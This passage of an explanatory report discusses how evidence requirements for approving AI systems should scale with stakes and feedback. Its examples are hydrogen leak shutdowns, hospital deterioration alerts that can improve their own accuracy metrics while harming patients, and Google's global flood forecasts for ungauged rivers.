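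Defenders reply that every method of approval depends on an argument, and that a safety case at least records the argument so that critics can challenge it. An engineer who only follows a checklist may never have to explain why the listed steps make this particular system safe. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording specific doubts within the argument and resolving each one before approval.

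This reply is convincing only if someone outside the project looks for those doubts and has the power to stop it. There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, so their value depends heavily on the quality of the criticism. The hydrogen station could give an engineer who did not build the forecaster two weeks to find a leak the safety case does not cover, and the authority to refuse approval. She might test the sensor that reads zero, then a leak in a poorly ventilated corner, and then how a tired operator responds when the forecast looks safe and the ship is already late.

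## How should requirements differ with the stakes and with feedback?

The engineer who reviews the hydrogen forecaster has to decide how much evidence is enough to approve it. If she required the same evidence for every system, a fog forecasting system would be as hard to approve as a reactor shutdown system. Most schemes therefore require more evidence for some systems than for others, but they differ on whether the amount should depend on the severity of the harm, the machine's authority, the protection people have without it, or the chance that someone will notice its mistakes.

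### Four ways to grade evidence

Many rules start with how severe the harm could be. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's three levels of risk: the Act bans AI systems with unacceptable risk, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk ones, and encourages voluntary codes for the rest. The best argument for this approach is that some harms can't be undone, so nobody should learn about them by trial and error. Severity is also easy to judge early, since an owner knows that an explosion is worse than a late train before having any data on either.

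But severity alone does not show how often harm will occur. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for approving AI systems, splits expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. Suppose the hydrogen station has a serious leak once in five years, the forecaster misses 20% of leaks, the trip fails once in 2,000 leaks, and an explosion would kill ten people. Missed leaks would then cause an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/2,000 × 10 = 0.0002 deaths a year. A hospital alert might miss 20% of 1,000 sepsis cases a year, and 1% of those patients might die because the lack of an alert reassured staff. The missed alerts would then lead to two deaths a year, 10,000 times as many, although each failure harms only one person.

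The more authority a machine has, the less time people usually have to catch its mistakes. An operator can reject a bad recommendation but not a command that has already closed a valve. Grading systems by authority alone is misleading when people follow advice without checking it, as many radiologists did in the experiment described earlier. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a scheme for testing generative AI in companies, therefore grades by authority and consequences together. Its lightest grade requires at least 100 checked outputs, which, even if none contained an error, would show only that errors occur less than about 3% of the time. The heaviest grade adds adversarial tests, independent validation and monitoring in use. An assistant that only writes drafts still gets a demanding grade if those drafts could do great harm.

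Requirements for a warning system should depend on how it compares with the protection people already have, because rejecting the system also leaves them at risk. A mediocre flood forecast may be a large improvement for a village that has none, but worse than what a city with a good forecast already uses. The comparison is misleading when evaluators choose a weak alternative, or assume there is none because they haven't looked for one.

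An organisation can start with modest evidence if mistakes come to light quickly, because it can withdraw the system if it does badly. If mistakes stay hidden, it needs stronger evidence before it starts using the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from hiring, where employers mostly see the performance of the people they hired and so rarely learn that they wrongly rejected someone. Even a visible mistake can come too late to learn from. Everyone would notice if an earthquake warning failed in a great earthquake, but by then the harm would be done.

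These considerations are hard to combine into a single number. *R-BED* produces no overall score, so that strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for missing evidence of another. This seems right for warnings, since accurate forecasts do not compensate for a broken siren. However, the framework's new elements, including its rules for how closely to monitor a system, are untested.

### What feedback changes

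A weather forecast does not change the weather, so evaluators can score an AI model and a physics-based model on the same storm, however people responded to either forecast. Forecasters around the north-west Pacific have done this with typhoons, and Véronique Bouchet reports that the AI models' track forecasts were generally better. Such tests continue at no risk to anyone after a model goes into service, so a weather centre can launch a model on reasonable evidence and correct faults as they appear.

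This clean test is no longer possible for a hospital alert once staff start acting on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's accuracy can improve because the model is harming patients. The usual advice to monitor accuracy closely after launch may therefore not reveal the harm.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to reduce over-treatment. It decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 45% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, but that only 25% of the fast-growing group survive that long without it.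 Withholding treatment from that group widens the survival gap from 15 to 35 percentage points. If the groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.68. A monitoring team would see the model's performance improve, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months.

The opposite can also happen, as with the sepsis alerts described earlier. If a hospital starts giving high-risk patients an effective treatment, the AUROC falls because the model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. They prove these results for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, which makes accuracy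 after launch even harder to interpret.

A randomised trial can solve this problem, but more monitoring of the same kind can't. An alert with moderate stakes may therefore need a trial even when a forecast with much higher stakes does not.

Automatic shutdown also interferes with its own test, because once the valves close nobody can know whether the leak would have caused an explosion. But a separate gas meter can show whether hydrogen had reached 4%, and engineers can release test gas whenever they like. Because evaluators can measure the danger itself, feedback matters much less here than in patient monitoring, where no meter can show whether a patient who recovered would otherwise have got worse.

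A weather forecast can be tested cleanly, but the test doesn't cover how people respond to the forecast. A storm's recorded track doesn't show whether anyone left home because of the warning, so a weather service that claims its warnings save lives needs a comparison, just as a hospital does.

### Should severity still come first?

If the most dangerous systems should get the most expensive tests and feedback is a technical detail, it may seem perverse to demand a randomised trial for an alert that affects one patient at a time but not for a storm forecast that could affect thousands of people.

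An organisation needs to be surer when errors would be more severe, but feedback determines which kinds of evidence can make it sure. The objection misses this distinction because it treats a trial as simply more evidence. A hospital that records the outcomes of 100,000 alerts instead of 1,000 gets a more precise version of the same misleading figure. Randomising storm forecasts would add nothing to a test of their accuracy, because both models can already forecast every storm. When the stakes are higher, the weather service should run the two models together for longer, replay more extreme storms and keep a better fallback.

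Severity should still take priority over feedback when a single failure could destroy a town. Even with clear feedback, developers should not launch such a system early to learn from its mistakes, because the first mistake could be that failure. At the other extreme, a reminder to retake a patient's temperature has strong feedback, but the stakes hardly justify a trial of thousands of patients. Feedback should affect requirements most between these extremes, where mistakes are serious enough to matter and common enough for a trial to detect.

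### The cost of waiting

If a system works, a trial also harms the people who go without it. Suppose a hospital group treats 200,000 patients a year, of whom about 4,000 die. Its doctors think there is an 80% chance that a new alert would prevent 400 deaths a year, and a 20% chance that it would cause 400 by drawing staff away from other patients. Adopting the alert immediately would save 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 400 = 240 lives a year on average. A one-year trial that withholds alerts from half the patients would save 120 fewer.

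In return, the trial can expose a harmful alert, which would save 400 lives in every later year. With a 20% chance of harm, this is worth 80 lives a year on average, so the trial makes up for its cost after a year and a half of later use. In general, if *q* is the chance of harm and the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the time needed is

$$\frac{1-2q}{2q}\ \text{years}$$

With *q* at 5% this comes to nine years, and the hospital might well replace the model before then. The hospital would do better to adopt the alert and look for a less burdensome check, such as introducing the alert ward by ward. The calculation assumes the trial gives the right answer. With 100,000 patients in each group, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect this large, or less if the hospital randomised whole wards.

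It also assumes that the hospital would never discover the harm without a trial, which is realistic only because its feedback is poor. A weather centre that adopted a much worse model would find out within weeks by running it in parallel with the old one. Delay is therefore hardest to justify where mistakes are easy to see and people have no other protection. Flood forecasting in poor countries, the usual example, meets these conditions less well than it first appears to.

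### Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

Engineers usually adjust a flood model to one river, using long records from a gauge that measures its flow. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that presented Google's first global flood model, reports that only a few per cent of the world's river basins have a gauge. It cites a World Bank estimate that raising flood warning in developing countries to the standard of developed ones would save an average of 23,000 lives a year. Better forecasts would account for only part of that figure, since the upgrade would cover whole warning systems.

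Google's model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one day at a time and retains information from earlier days. It predicts a river's daily flow from a year of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and geographical facts about the river basin. The researchers used 5,680 gauges and tested the model on gauges and years left out of its training, so each gauged river could stand in for an ungauged one.

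They compared it with GloFAS, a physics-based global system that ECMWF operates for the European Union. A five-year flood is a flow that a river reaches once in five years on average. For floods up to that size, the AI forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. The measure of reliability was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real, *P*, with the hit rate, *R*:

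$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For five-year floods, the AI model's average score for the current day ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means the model misses about four floods in five and about four in five of its alarms are false. The model was a real advance on GloFAS, but that doesn't show it is reliable enough to act on. Nearing and colleagues also acknowledge that there is often no way to check reliability on a river without a gauge.

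Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, re-tested the published results using the original code. The original test counted a hit if the predicted and actual floods came within two days of each other. It also defined a flood separately for the model and the river. Suppose a river's real ten-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres a second, but the model's flows run low and its own ten-year flood is 700. In the original test, a prediction of 750 counted as a flood warning. Li and colleagues required the prediction to pass the real threshold on the right day. These are the results for the current day, with all rivers pooled:

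| Size of flood | Missed, original test | False alarms, original test | Missed, stricter test | False alarms, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The false alarm columns give the share of alarms that were false. The AI model still did better than GloFAS in both tests, but Li and colleagues argue that GloFAS is a weak benchmark because many countries use models adjusted to their own rivers.

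The stricter test is probably too harsh. If the model predicts a flood one day early, the test counts a false alarm on the first day and a miss on the second, even though a family would benefit from the extra day. On a river with no gauge, a warning service also has no real threshold and must use the model's own. But the original test is too lenient, because it accepts a flood predicted two days after it happened. A more useful test would accept early warnings and reject late ones, with a tolerance that suits each river. Even under the original test, the model's results are poor for ten-year floods, and forecasts for later days would be worse.

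Those results are for version 1. Google now runs version 2, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, tested at more than 1,200 gauges. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared error of the forecasts *x* with the error from always predicting the river's average flow:

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum(x_i-y_i)^2}{\sum(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

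A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. On rivers whose gauges the model had trained on, version 2 was as accurate six days ahead as version 1 was for the current day. On rivers treated as ungauged, the kind that most need a global model, the gain in lead time was only one day. Seven days ahead, the median score was 0.64 on the gauged rivers and 0.48 on those treated as ungauged.

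This score covers the river's flow throughout the year, so it does not show how many floods version 2 misses. Adding forecasts from the AI weather model GraphCast improved the timing but made the predicted flow vary less, which may flatten flood peaks.

Outside comparisons are now easier to make. *AIFL* (2026) presents another global AI model and finds that Google's model did better at 57% of 1,218 stations. An agency could use one model to check the other, but Google's model also did poorly at 35% of the stations where AIFL did badly, so agreement between them gives only limited reassurance.

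Agencies have mostly used Google's forecasts alongside other information. Google's *How AI flood forecasting can help communities in need* describes a 2023 pilot in which a data centre of the UN's humanitarian office sent aid organisations in Nigeria alerts based on the forecasts. More recently, WMO ran a pilot study with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam on how AI could complement national forecasting. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* explains that the company has also released its software so that agencies can train it on their own data and keep control of that data.

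In Mali, the Red Cross has a plan to release aid when the water upstream passes a fixed level, which gives at most four days' notice. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* compares this trigger with the two global forecasting systems, using river measurements and records of flood damage. In areas that flood often, both systems were good enough to act on more than four days ahead. They also covered more of the country. The study suggests that the plan could work with seven days' notice. This evidence is more useful than a global average because it concerns a particular decision and compares the AI with the warning people already have.

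### Is a lower bar right where no warning exists?

Under the cost-loss rule, a forecast with many false alarms can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026) describes how the charity GiveDirectly sent cash to people at risk before a flood in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024, starting with $105 each. If 32% of alarms are real, as in the lenient test for ten-year floods, a $105 action is worthwhile when it prevents more than about $330 of damage in a real flood. If only 7% are real, it has to prevent more than $1,500. A false alarm also wastes less with cash than with most other responses, because a poor family can use the money even if the river stays low.

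Evacuation is different because each false alarm could lose a family several days' income or leave a harvest unguarded. At 32%, the family would leave home about twice for nothing for every real flood, and at 7% about 13 times. These losses are harder to bear for a household with no savings than for a rich one, so false alarms matter even where there are no other warnings. They may also reduce trust in any better service that comes later. The evidence on this is mixed, and the tornado studies described earlier come from the United States, so they are a poor guide to how farmers on the Niger would respond.

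The Kogi payments show that early help is possible, but they are weak evidence for the AI forecasts. GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, 53 to 15 days before the floods peaked on 21 October. Google predicts river floods up to seven days ahead, according to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), so its forecast of the peak can't have triggered the payments. GiveDirectly also used other forecasts and local knowledge, and residents monitored the water. Identity checks delayed some payments, and people without phones were harder to reach. Google's charitable arm helped fund the work, according to Diaz and Royz.

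Such places may need the ability to act on warnings more than they need better forecasts. Pelumi and Ogunwumi (2026) write in *From early warnings to anticipatory action* that flood forecasting in Nigeria has improved but that too many families still cannot act in time when they know a flood is coming.

Mistakes are also harder to see where records are poor. For its newer forecasts of flash floods in cities, Google compiled past floods from news reports. heise online's *Groundsource* reports that in manual checks, 60% of the extracted events had exactly the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough for practical use. A flood that no journalist covered would be missing, so a correct forecast of it would look like a false alarm. A flood may also leave little damage to record if people move their belongings in time.

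Less accurate forecasts are therefore acceptable for some uses. A forecast that is wrong two times out of three is good enough to prompt people to check the river, charge their phones or move grain to a higher shelf, and to prompt an aid agency to prepare payments. Ordering an evacuation requires a second source as well, such as a rising water level upstream. Whatever the use, people need to be told how often the forecasts are wrong on rivers like theirs. Google's *Flood Hub*, the public website for the forecasts, describes flood conditions as approximate and advises users to check official sources, but this is of little help to people who have no official source.

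The lower bar should also be temporary, because otherwise poor countries could be left indefinitely with warnings that rich ones would reject. Volunteers in 100 villages could read a painted measuring post every day. If each village flooded every two years, they would record about 50 floods a year. Neighbouring villages often flood in the same storm, so the floods would provide fewer than 50 independent tests, but they would still quickly show whether the warnings deserved more trust. The readings could also help train the model, and version 2 improved far more on rivers where it had such data.

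### Four deployments compared

Entries marked R rest on a published standard, law or operating rule. All the others rest on argument.

| | Flood forecast where none existed | AI weather model beside a physics-based one | Hospital deterioration alert | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Many deaths after a miss; lost income after a false alarm | Late or misplaced warnings over a wide area | Usually one patient at a time, but often | An explosion after a miss; lost production after a false trip |
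| Alternative | Local knowledge, sometimes readings from upstream | The physics-based forecast | Nurses' checks and simple scoring rules | A conventional trip |
| Time for human review | Hours to days | Hours to days | Minutes to hours | None |
| Feedback | Little on the river, more on damage records | None on the weather | Strong | Hides whether an accident would have followed, but not whether gas was present |
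| Evidence to demand | Misses and false alarms for each size of flood on withheld gauges; local readings after launch; proof that messages arrive | A parallel run through every season, with separate scores for extremes; upgrades that improve forecasts, realism or products (R, ECMWF's rule for its physics-based model) | A silent trial, then a randomised comparison; logs and human oversight (R, if the EU AI Act classes the alert as high-risk) | A failure rate that meets the integrity level, and regular tests of the equipment (R); proof that any AI cannot block the conventional trip |

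The published rules are most specific about shutdown, where industries have decades of experience with conventional equipment. Of the requirements supported only by argument, a randomised comparison in hospitals is the most expensive. A hospital could reasonably accept weaker evidence if another hospital had already tested the same alert on similar patients, with similar staff and the same instructions for responding to it.

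The table classifies uses, so the same software can move from one column to another. Suppose a dam operator connected the flood forecast to the dam's gates so that they opened automatically before a predicted flood. Nobody would have time to review the forecast, and a false alarm could send water onto people downstream. Each release would also change the flow that evaluators use to score the forecast. The operator would need the evidence listed for an automatic shutdown, even if the same model had sent useful flood messages to villages for years.
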